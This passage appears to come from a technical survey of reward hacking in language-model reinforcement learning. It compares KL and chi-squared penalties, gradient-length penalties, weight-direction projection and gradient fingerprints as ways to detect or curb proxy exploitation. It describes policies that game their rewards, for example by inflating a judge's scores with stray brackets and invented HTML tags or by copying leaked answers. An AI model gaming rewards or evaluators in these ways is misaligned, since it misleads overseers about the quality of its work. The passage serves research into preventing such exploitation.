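Replacing 10 with a larger number increases the gain, and the KL still goes to zero. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, however large β is. If the proxy scores were normally distributed with the same variance of 4, a gain of 15 would require a KL of at least 28 nats.

This result doesn't require the error to be independent of V. If V is light-tailed, a tiny KL also means a tiny gain in V, so the policy gets a huge proxy reward but is no more useful than the starting model. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to calling this outcome catastrophic, since it is only as bad as not optimising at all. The objection is fair when V is light-tailed, but the companion post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that V could fall without limit when it is heavy-tailed too. The post also warns that such a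 policy is hard to spot. At t = 10,000, 999 outputs in 1,000 are ordinary outputs of the starting model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both grow, in which case V may grow as well. If training instead holds KL at a fixed target, they expect V to stay near its starting level, because once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary outputs does.

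### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores both for Starling 7B-alpha on ordinary text and for a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, on 30,000 random token sequences. The best sequence their search found for Starling was so improbable under Llama 7B-chat that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. If scores were normally distributed, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise its average reward by about five standard deviations. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out better exploits.

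Other rewards are more likely to have heavy tails. The companion post mentions financial returns, bugs in physics simulators that produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and a rater with an unbounded scale whom a model might manipulate into giving an enormous score. Limiting the reward to a fixed range, as rubric scores and pass-or-fail tests already do, removes the problem. But a limit can introduce its own error if, for example, a trading agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one and so has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

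### Light-tailed, independent error

When the error W is light-tailed and independent of V, training with a KL penalty raises V. The best policy for the penalised objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since U = V + W, this factor is exp(V/β) × exp(W/β). The second part is independent of V, so V has the same distribution as if the developers had trained on V itself with the same β.

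Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β shrinks. Their statement also covers exponential tails, but the penalised objective then has no maximum once β is small enough, so the result needs somewhat thinner tails.

In this case, weakening the penalty always raises V, so the penalty isn't protecting V. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

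### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero over the starting policy's behaviour. They do not assume independence or light tails. They prove that a well-fitted proxy meets their condition, with r at least 0.8 if its mean squared error over that behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance.

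Let z_U and z_V be the two rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting policy's outputs. Then

z_U = r z_V + √(1 − r²) ε

where the residual ε has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with z_V over those outputs. The danger is that training raises ε instead of z_V. To limit this, Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y), summing over all outputs y

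Since ε averages zero under π₀, its average under the new policy π is Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) ε(y). Each term is the product of (π(y) − π₀(y))/√π₀(y) and √π₀(y) ε(y). Summing the squares of each factor over y and taking square roots gives √χ² for the first and 1 for the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the original sum is at most the product of these two values, so the average residual can rise by at most √χ².

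Let G_U and G_V be the gains in proxy and true reward, in standard deviations. Since G_U is r G_V plus √(1 − r²) times the residual's gain,

G_V ≥ ( G_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the residual accounts for at most 0.6 of the gain. The true reward must therefore rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

The same inequality applied to z_U shows that G_U can't exceed √χ², so 0.5 is the best guarantee the formula can give at this distance. Only the policy π(y) = π₀(y)(1 + z_U(y)) reaches the maximum proxy gain, and its true gain is higher than 0.5, since it equals the correlation, 0.8. The formula gives a lower figure because it assumes the residual rises as much as the distance allows, but a policy that raised the residual that much could not also raise z_V within the same distance.

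For best-of-n, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no two outputs tie, which helps show how much optimisation the guarantee covers. If the proxy scores are normal and r is 0.8, the guaranteed true gain is 0.45 standard deviations for 5 samples and 0.05 for 20, and no gain is guaranteed at 22. If both rewards are jointly normal, the actual gain at 22 samples is about 1.5 standard deviations, so a developer who relied on the guarantee would stop far too early. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has the same form, with r as the cosine of the angle, and the same weakness.

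Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r there are tasks where the guarantee is never positive, even though some policy improves both rewards. Maximising the right-hand side of the formula is still safe in these tasks, because the starting policy scores zero on it and any policy that scores zero or more has a true reward at least as high as the starting policy's.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare exploits far more than KL does. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed example, as t grows from 100 to a million, the KL shrinks towards zero while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 9,000 to 91 million. If the proxy's variance is finite, G_U can't exceed √χ², so a large proxy gain is impossible at a tiny chi-squared divergence.

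### Measuring distance by the states an agent reaches

For an agent that acts over many steps, the guarantee applies to occupancy measures, which record how often the agent takes each action in each state. Developers normally penalise differences between action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

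A policy can exploit a proxy even when its actions stay close to the starting policy's. In blood glucose control, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A language model that answers a single prompt doesn't have this problem, because measuring distance by actions is then equivalent to measuring it by the states the policy reaches. The two measures are likely to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

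Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. Occupancy can't be computed directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the starting policy's, and estimated the divergence from that network's output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with occupancy measured over states and actions together.

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
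|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Almost every penalty prevented most of the loss in true reward caused by unpenalised training. For glucose and pandemic policy, only the occupancy penalties clearly improved on the starting model. The evidence that chi-squared penalties work better than KL penalties is weaker. For the language model, the chi-squared advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The results also use the best penalty strength in each case, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble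 finding.

### KL penalties in language-model training

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL. It made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, and for reasons they could not explain, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

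This is compatible with the large benefit from a penalty in the language-model row of the table, because that row compares finished runs. Stopping the unpenalised run early might also have avoided much of the loss.

A more recent test also found no benefit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to zero and to four values from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting policies hacked the reward in similar ways. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty did reduce exploitation but also lowered performance.

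Penalising distance from the starting policy does the most harm when that policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty then keeps the policy close to bad behaviour, while a weak one allows exploitation again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also argues that the penalty limits learning, and proposes penalising the length of the policy gradient instead.

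### Averaging several proxies

Developers can also reduce the error itself by averaging several reward models. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse this for the best policy under a KL penalty. They first show that its gain in V is a covariance over the starting model's outputs:

gain in V = Cov( V, exp(U/β) / E[exp(U/β)] )

An error of 2 points multiplies an output's weight by exp(2/β), which is about 7 when β is 1 and about 3,000 when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore describe the loss from an imperfect proxy as growing exponentially as the penalty weakens. The weight on the errors does grow this fast, but the loss also depends on which outputs have the errors. If the error is independent of V, the formula gives no loss at any β.

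The formula lets a developer compare reward models before training by scoring samples from the starting model with each proxy and with a trusted evaluator. In experiments, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in the reward used for training, but more were needed when β was small. A sample of that size would almost never contain an exploit that occurs once in a million samples.

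Suppose an ensemble averages n reward models from independent training runs. As n grows, the V of the policy trained on their average approaches the V of a policy trained on the mean of all possible runs, and the difference shrinks like 1/√n. Averaging 16 models cuts their independent errors to a quarter of the size but leaves shared errors unchanged. If every model overrates the same kind of output by 2 points, the policy still gives that kind of output about 3,000 times too much weight at β = 0.25. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model often share errors.

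The rate is little help in estimating how many models are enough, because the constant in the worst-case bound is about 5 billion when rewards are between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no new experiments on ensembles or reward hacking and relied on earlier studies for both.

In measurements on a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum reward for its KL divergence from the starting model. DPO and two policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

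### Short moves to exploits and long moves to good answers

A method that stays closer to the starting model isn't necessarily safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which offers a framework and no new language-model experiments, gives an example with three outputs that start out equally likely. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores the second as 1 and the others as 0. Changing the probabilities to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) moves the model a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the start and lowers the average proxy error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to (0.33, 0.4, 0.27) moves it only 0.013 nats but raises the error to 0.4.

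An optimiser wouldn't choose the longer move here, because it lowers the proxy. But the conclusion also holds when both moves raise the proxy equally:

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.30 | 1 | −1 |
| Excellent answer | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Moving 0.1 of probability from ordinary answers to exploits lowers V by 0.1 and requires a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the starting model. Raising V by 0.1 by moving the same probability to excellent answers requires 0.17 nats. Because exploits and excellent answers have the same score, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Exploits therefore remain 30 times as common as excellent answers at every β, and V falls as both become more frequent.

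*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in training with automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the share of exploits among accepted answers. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned that share to its starting level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only where training would otherwise have increased the share of exploits.

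## Whether gradients and weight changes reveal exploitation

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, regardless of direction. Exploitation might leave traces in the gradients or in the weight changes they produce, which would let a developer detect or avoid it without measuring the true objective V. In 2026, researchers looked for such traces in the steepness of the proxy around the current parameters, the main direction of the weight change, and the gradients of individual answers.

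### Exploits as sharp maxima

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, starts from the idea that exploits are fragile. For example, a language model acting as a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of an odd arrangement of brackets, but a slightly different arrangement would lose those marks. The exploit is then at a sharp maximum of the proxy U, where a small change in the parameters greatly lowers the score. A good answer usually stays good when its wording changes a little, so it is at a flat maximum. Training that favours flat maxima might therefore avoid the exploit without having to stay near the starting model.

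The theoretical argument is that short gradients lead to flat maxima, flat maxima to stable scores, and stable scores to an accurate proxy. Penalising the length of the gradient steers training towards parameters where no change within some radius lowers the average score by much. Suppose the policy's outputs are points in a continuous space, scattered around a mean with Gaussian noise, so that changing the parameters moves the mean. If the proxy is smooth, nearby outputs at a flat maximum rarely have very different proxy scores.

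The last part of the argument assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between outputs. If two outputs lie within δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K, with K above Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the difference. Let P be the share of sampled pairs like this. Let σ be the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one output. The proxy's average loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

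2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

If K is 3, Lδ is 0.5 and a tenth of the pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.02 nats. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats.

By this inequality, sharp differences in score between neighbouring outputs prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but a proxy can also be inaccurate without them. For example, a proxy that gives every output the same score is perfectly flat and useless. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their method avoids flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

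Text is also discrete, so the proof needs a measure of distance under which the true reward changes gradually. Similarity in meaning might work for summaries, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. A smaller problem is that the proof bounds the flat region in output space from above, using the largest factor by which the map from parameters to outputs stretches a change, while a guarantee would need the smallest factor.

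### Penalising the gradient's length

To apply the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues compute a second gradient a short way back down the slope:

g = ∇U(θ) and g′ = ∇U(θ − εg)

θ ← θ + α [ g + (γ/ε)(g′ − g) ]

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and ε the length of the step back. The correction shortens the update where the slope is getting steeper, because g′ is shorter than g there, and lengthens it where the slope is levelling off, because g′ is longer. The penalty therefore slows the climb into a sharp peak. In the mathematics experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so the bracket reduces to g′ alone. Updating with g′ alone is a simple version of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method for finding flat regions.

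Computing the second gradient adds little time because the method reuses the answers it has already sampled. In one set-up, it lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty is zero there too. The penalty therefore leaves the height of every peak unchanged and can only affect which peak training reaches.

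Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, an indirect way of finding flat regions. This method keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the starting model in it with the current policy. If every round reached its optimum, the rounds' factors of exp(U/β) would multiply, and k rounds would give the same policy as one run with a penalty coefficient of β/k.

When the researchers trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, resets and a weaker fixed penalty reached similar proxy scores, but resets gave a clearly higher gold score. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, but less than resets did. Scored by the gold reward model, the summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and made almost no difference for the third.

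The same run provides the most direct evidence for the theory. At the start of each round, the gradient's length jumped while the reward rose, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The proxy's loss on the policy's current outputs fell with it, as did the sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 random parameter changes. All three may have fallen together only because learning slowed. Random changes also seldom point in the steepest direction, so they can miss a narrow drop.

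### Results with three kinds of proxy

The explicit penalty did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a learned reward model, a rule or a language model acting as judge. The first three rows below give win rates against reference answers on instruction-following tasks. GPT-4.1-Nano judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

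| Proxy and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

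The clearest exploitation occurred in the judge experiments, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model received the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to inflate its scores with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Scores rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the gradient's length increased as this began. The gradient also lengthened during the rapid learning after each reference reset, so a longer gradient is not specific to exploitation.

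With rule-based rewards, an answer could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to another 3 for formatting, but training without the gradient penalty concentrated on formatting. Adding the penalty gave higher accuracy and slightly worse formatting.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy was 57.6% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the penalty and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it.

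The comparison with KL is less reliable for mathematics than for the reward models. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best KL strength in the reward-model tests but used a fixed value in the mathematics tests. They also did not tune the strength of the gradient penalty for mathematics, though they tried two learning rates for it. When they repeated the whole 1.5B reward-model experiment twice, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time. Reference resets did slightly better than both penalties with the most accurate reward model.

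### When the main direction of change turns

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a preliminary workshop study by Wenlong Deng, Jiaji Huang and colleagues, looks at the weights instead of the slope of the proxy. Most of a language model's parameters belong to weight matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers h into another list, Wh. Let ΔW be the change in a matrix since training began. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

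ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

For an input h, the weight change adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁, σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ and so on to the output, where the σs are numbers, not the logistic function. Each v picks out a feature of the input, and the matching u is the direction the output moves. Deng, Huang and colleagues follow the leading direction u₁, citing earlier work in which the leading part of the change accounted for much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

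In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. The prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, so the model could copy it instead of solving the problem. In a clean run, the cosine between the leading directions at steps 20 and 80 averaged around 0.8 across layers. In the exploiting run, it was about 0.2 lower and sometimes fell below 0.1 in the worst layers. Including the five leading directions gave the same pattern.

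A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and one of 0.6 to 53 degrees. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so on average even the exploiting run kept much of its early direction. The proxy reward in ordinary training approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, so steps 20 and 80 fall on either side of the switch to copying. But any change of strategy might turn the weights the same way, so showing that the turn is specific to exploitation would require a run in which the model switched to a better honest method.

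A model can learn to use an exploit without changing how it represents the relevant concepts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts from a model's internal activations before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarities between the earlier and later directions were at least 0.99, even in a model that had learned to exploit its coding environment. Developers can therefore track a direction associated with shortcuts throughout training, but its stability doesn't show when the model uses it.

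### Projecting updates onto clean directions

To prevent the turn, Deng, Huang and colleagues first train briefly on clean examples with supervised learning. They take the K leading output directions of the resulting weight change as the columns of a matrix U_c. During reinforcement learning they replace each gradient matrix G with

G∥ = U_c Λ U_cᵀ G

U_cᵀG keeps the parts of the gradient that lie along the clean directions and discards the rest. The diagonal matrix Λ weights each direction by its share of the K singular values, so the most important directions in clean training count most. The method doesn't restrict the input features v, so a model could still learn to respond to the leaked answer if the response moved its outputs along a clean direction. Adam's rescaling of individual entries can also move the final update out of the clean subspace.

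The table gives the true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

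The difference after two epochs is very large, mainly because the projection avoids the collapse. Ordinary training peaked at 0.505, so a developer who could measure V would have got nearly as good a result by stopping at the peak. The projection is useful when developers can't tell when to stop.

It is uncertain how long the protection lasts. With one direction, the model hadn't switched to the exploit by step 400. With five or ten directions, Deng, Huang and colleagues say only that it remained unhacked until step 200. If their batch size counts sampled answers, an epoch is about 95 steps, so the two-epoch results come from just before step 200.

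The study reports no repeated runs, so its results could also be due to chance. In *hacktrace* (2026), a coding study, ten unpenalised runs differed only in their random seed. By the end, seven were exploiting the visible tests, two had collapsed, and one was neither exploiting the tests nor solving any problems. The timing of exploitation also varied between identical runs in Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's SimHack experiments. Even so, all three of the study's projected runs kept their true reward, while all three runs with other methods lost it. If the method made no difference, the three losses would all fall on the runs with other methods one time in 20.

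### An exploit can be flat

In this test, the gradient penalty doubled the true reward after one epoch, from 0.19 to 0.39, but did not prevent its collapse to zero. Ackermann and colleagues found much longer-lasting benefits. The difference could be due to the kind of exploit.

Tricking a judge with brackets may work only for particular strings, whereas copying a leaked answer works on every prompt. A model that copies reliably will probably keep doing so after a small change to its parameters. Once nearly all sampled answers get full marks, the policy gradient is small, so reliable copying is a flat maximum by that measure. Ackermann and colleagues warned that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima and even cause exploitation, though they hadn't seen this in their own experiments.

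This explanation remains untested, because Deng, Huang and colleagues report neither the gradient's length nor the sharpness at the exploit. They also don't report the strength of the gradient penalty, and it may have been too weak. Ackermann and colleagues searched over a hundredfold range of strengths for two of the reward-model experiments. But a weak penalty wouldn't by itself explain why SAM, which also seeks flat regions, collapsed too.

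In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so we can't tell from those results whether a decline was prevented or only delayed. The MATH run is better evidence of a lasting benefit, since accuracy held up for 1,000 steps.

The two studies use different tasks, models and exploits, so neither replicates the other. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training to language models with checkable rewards and reports benefits, but for a different problem, distribution sharpening. The conflicting results rule out sharpness as a general definition of exploitation. A penalty on steep gradients may work well against fragile exploits but only slow down reliable ones.

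### Gradients of single answers

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) try to identify which individual answers exploit the reward. For each answer y, they use the gradient of log π(y), which policy gradient training multiplies by the answer's advantage. Two answers with the same reward can therefore move the model's weights in different directions, and the researchers expected this to happen with exploiting and honest answers.

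Full gradients have billions of entries, so the method compresses them:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most.
2. Attach small trainable matrices to those layers and compute the gradient only for them.
3. Project the result at random onto 1,024 numbers, which roughly preserves angles, and scale it to length 1.
4. Divide the answers into two clusters by the similarity of these fingerprints.
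5. Have a strong language model inspect the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster, and treat the cluster with more honest answers as the honest one.

To test the method, the researchers needed to know which correct answers were exploits. For mathematics and coding, they planted the same kind of hint as Deng, Huang and colleagues, then replaced it with a wrong one. An answer counted as honest if the model was right with either hint, and as an exploit if it was right only with the correct hint. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess the right option without valid reasoning, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

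The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are truly positive with the share of positives that the method flags. Fingerprints scored around 80% on logic and coding. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer scored about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on coding.

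In mathematics the score was 77% at step 5, 76% at step 10 and 67% at step 15, but only 16% at step 20, when 92% of answers were exploits. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the failure to the clustering, which tends to make groups of similar size even when almost all the answers belong in one group. Flagging every answer at step 20 would give an F1 of 96%, if exploits count as the positive class. The method is therefore more useful early in training, provided somebody checks that the answers include both exploits and non-exploits.

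Clustering the model's internal representations instead of its gradients gave 65%, 66% and 61% at the first three of these checkpoints, so using gradients improved the result but didn't account for all of it. Gradient length added very little. At step 5, it averaged 0.23 for exploits in mathematics and 0.24 for honest answers, with standard deviations of about 0.1. A long gradient therefore can't identify an individual exploit, though this doesn't contradict the claim about sharp maxima, which concerns the gradient of the average reward.

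In coding, the inspection step also overestimated how many examples in the better cluster were honest. The inspecting model judged at least 94% of them honest on average, but the figure was between 55% and 59% on the counterfactual test. The inspection still picked the right cluster, since the figure for the worse cluster was under 10% on the same test.

Wang, Pham and colleagues then used the fingerprints to select training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before exploits became dominant, sampled new answers, and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones whose fingerprints suggested no exploitation.

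| True accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 |

Most of the recovery in mathematics came from stopping early. Choosing answers by fingerprint rather than at random added about 5 percentage points in mathematics and about 7 in coding, and raised accuracy on the logic questions from 48.3% to 53.5%.

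### Clean data and planted loopholes

The gradient penalty needs no examples of honest behaviour during training, although choosing its strength may require a trusted evaluation. The projection needs clean examples with solutions. The methods that Deng, Huang and colleagues compared it with didn't use those examples, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data. A fairer comparison would give every method the same supervised training first. Fingerprints need only 32 inspected answers per checkpoint, but the inspector must recognise an exploit it didn't know about beforehand.

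A planted hint makes exploitation easier to study, because removing or changing the hint reveals the true reward. But it is also unusually uniform, since the same trick works on every prompt, and this should favour methods that look for one change of direction in the weights or one cluster of gradients. Natural exploits may be more varied. On the logic questions, which had no planted hint, a third cluster appeared at step 25 and lowered the two-cluster method's score. The exploit in Ackermann and colleagues' judge experiments was not planted either, so the claim about sharpness has somewhat better support outside artificial loopholes than the claim about direction.

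### The cosine that nobody has tracked

None of these methods measures the gradient cosine between the proxy and the true objective, but language-model training has an exact formula for it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, consider a group of sampled answers to one prompt. Let sᵢ be the gradient that makes answer i more likely, and let Aᵢ and Âᵢ be its advantages under the true and proxy rewards. The two policy gradients are the averages of Aᵢsᵢ and Âᵢsᵢ, so the cosine depends only on the advantages and the inner products sᵢ·sⱼ. If the sᵢ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine equals the correlation between the proxy and true scores.

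Suppose that three of eight answers are correct, four are exploits and one is wrong, and that the proxy accepts all but the wrong one. In the table below, the scores stay fixed and only the similarity between answers changes. Any two gradients that don't match are perpendicular.

| Answers with matching gradients | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| The four exploits | −0.10 |
| The four exploits, and separately the three correct answers | 0.11 |

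When exploits resemble one another, reinforcing one reinforces them all, and a small step on the proxy can lower V. Fingerprints also work best when exploits are similar, because they rely on exploits forming a cluster. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes simulations that began with the same acceptance rate and share of exploits. Correctness either rose throughout or soon began to fall, depending only on the features of the rejected answers. In simulations from *Wrong the Same Way*, a policy that shared parameters across prompts ended with between 5% and 100% exploits, depending on the conditions. Separate policies for each prompt always ended with a smaller share of exploits than the starting model.

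Wang, Lu and colleagues use the formula to decide which prompts should get a true label when the proxy is the model's own majority answer. This proxy's errors arise naturally, and training on it alone improved performance at first and then ruined it. Their method predicts where the proxy and true advantages differ most and requests labels there. With 20% of prompts labelled this way, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 37.1%, compared with 32.2% when the prompts to label were chosen at random and 41.1% when all prompts were labelled. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach, weighting answers by how robust the sign of their advantage is to errors in the reward model.

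The closest published measurements compare single answers. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a compressed gradient of each correct answer with that of an expert's solution. On six problems, the cosine similarity averaged 0.45 when the answer used the expert's method and 0.13 when it used another. A low similarity to a trusted solution can therefore result from an honest alternative method as easily as from an exploit.

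Few studies, if any, seem to have measured the cosine between the full proxy and true gradients over a language model's training run. Experiments with planted hints would suit this measurement well, because the counterfactual test gives the true reward of every sampled answer, so researchers could estimate both gradients from the same samples.

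## What makes the divergence hard to measure in trained networks

Except in experiments with planted loopholes, researchers have to replace the true objective V with something they can measure, and every replacement has its own errors.

### Replacing the true objective

| Replacement for V | What counts as exploitation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | The proxy rises and the gold score doesn't | Errors that both models share |
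| Human evaluation | The proxy rises and people don't prefer the outputs | Faults that evaluators overlook |
| Held-out tests | An answer passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones | Shortcuts that pass both |
| Same task without the loophole | The score drops when the loophole is gone | Unknown loopholes, and exploits by models that could also do the work honestly |
| Correct hint swapped for a wrong one | The answer is right only with the correct hint | Exploits that don't use the hint |

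An imperfect evaluator does the most damage when its error rate changes during training. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used a language model to judge whether an agent had completed customer-service tasks. With a general-purpose rubric, the judge passed 17.3% of the runs that had failed. A rubric developed from runs with known outcomes reduced this to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs.

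Suppose such a judge passes every real success and 17% of failures. If the true success rate falls from 60% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 67% to 59%. But if the agent also learns to describe its failures more convincingly, so that 34% of them pass, the measured rate stays at 67%.

Hidden tests can be wrong too, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For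 example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The audit selected problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Even so, the 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the 500. These flaws remained even though three experts had independently checked every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

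Hidden tests fail some honest solutions and pass some memorised ones. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a memorised parameter name that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly specify. A rising score on hidden tests can therefore also reflect exploitation, with those tests as the proxy. Tests that check only the final result also can't detect invented reasoning behind a right answer, which Wang, Tian and colleagues class as a form of reward hacking.

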